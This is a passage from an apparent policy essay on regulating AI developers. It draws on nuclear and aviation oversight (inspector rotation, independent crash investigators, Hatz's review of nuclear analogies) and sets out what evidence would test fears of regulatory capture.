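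If an inspector needs six months to understand a developer's systems, this learning takes up a quarter of a two-year posting and only a tenth of a five-year one. But a developer that releases a model every two months would release 30 in five years, and the inspector would have worked with the same people on all of them. Rotating inspectors every two or three years may be a better compromise for AI than Wills's five, provided that the reviewer can hire enough people.

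A ban on staff returning to government jobs that promote the industry would not help the American testing centre, because its staff already work for the Commerce Department. Congress would first have to move the centre out of the department. The ban also would not cover jobs with developers, which would probably tempt an AI expert more than another government job.

Public minutes should transfer fairly easily to AI approval. A reviewer could record who attended, what the developer asked for and why officials agreed, while withholding any prompt that defeats a safeguard. The NSA would find this harder because the reason for its decisions is a classified threshold.

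The separate investigator is probably the most useful of the five. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but doesn't approve aircraft, so it has no earlier approval to defend. The Kemeny Commission and the Diet commission had the same advantage but disbanded after reporting. A permanent investigator for AI would have plenty of small incidents to learn from. It could start work before anyone decided whether to require approval, and even people who oppose an approving regulator could support it.

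Oversight by a legislature is less dependable. GAO's warnings to Congress about the NRC's inspections did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Legislators also hear from the same lobbyists as the regulator. An auditor like GAO, with permanent staff and no elections to win, is likely to be more useful than another committee.

None of these safeguards would move reviews to an earlier stage of training or create a penalty between a request and a shutdown. A legislature would have to grant those powers separately.

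### What the comparison with nuclear power can support

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four groups. Only one group covers safety regulation within a country. The others cover the early history of nuclear technology, strategy between states, and international agreements. Hatz describes the works on safety regulation as quite optimistic. They treat the NRC and the aviation regulator as possible models for AI, and recommend a single oversight body with a clear mandate and deep technical expertise. Her review doesn't discuss regulatory capture, which is the main reason to hesitate before copying those regulators.

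Hatz's selection of works may also favour the comparison between AI and nuclear cases. Hatz left out works that made no explicit recommendation for AI and works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case. Both rules are sensible in a review of lessons, but they would exclude many writers who think there are no lessons to draw.

Her main conclusion is that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ a great deal. It can supply concepts, show which approaches failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Nuclear licensing is most useful as a warning, which applies to AI if the reason behind it doesn't depend on reactors. The utility that ran Three Mile Island left a valve out of its quality checks because its own classification allowed it to. An AI developer that chose which of its models' abilities to test could make the same omission.

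Copying a nuclear rule is riskier. One of the works Hatz reviewed recommends "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to show that certain risks are below a limit set in advance. AI has no accepted equivalent of nuclear engineers' risk calculations, so a developer might satisfy such a rule with a number that nobody could check.

The comparison also can't show how likely an AI regulator is to be captured, because two accidents under two regulators are far too few to give a rate. Hatz reports similar cautions from several writers she reviewed.

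### What would change people's minds

Opponents of a central regulator expect it to give in to powerful companies or keep out small ones. The EU offers the closest test, because the Commission can now have a model withdrawn. If it did this to a leading developer despite the company's protests, and published a safety reason, the fear that it would give in would be harder to justify. The concern about keeping out small companies would look well founded if small developers left the European market while the largest gained customers.

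Supporters of private regulation need evidence that a regulator can stay strict when its customers are free to leave. The auditors that signatories of the White House accord must appoint by 31 December could provide some of it. An auditor that reported a serious failure and kept its contract would strengthen the case for both Ball's certifiers and Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. The case for both would be weaker if developers repeatedly replaced auditors after bad reports, but this would be less strong as evidence, because no public body licenses these auditors or can punish them for leniency.

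Continuous supervision depends on rotation and waiting periods keeping supervisors independent. Feinstein's method of comparing NRC inspectors could help measure whether they do. If supervisors moved between AI developers, researchers could check whether each one reported fewer problems as a posting went on, and whether the next one found problems that had been there all along. A large drop in reported problems, followed by a sudden rise when a new supervisor arrived, would suggest that developers were winning supervisors over and that postings should be shorter.

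Drafts and correspondence are the important evidence on whether companies already control AI policy. If officials repeatedly weakened rules at a developer's request, against their own experts' advice, the claim that withholding the power to approve protects nobody would be much stronger. If officials usually refused such requests, the present arrangement would look healthier, and creating a regulator with the power to approve would put more at risk.
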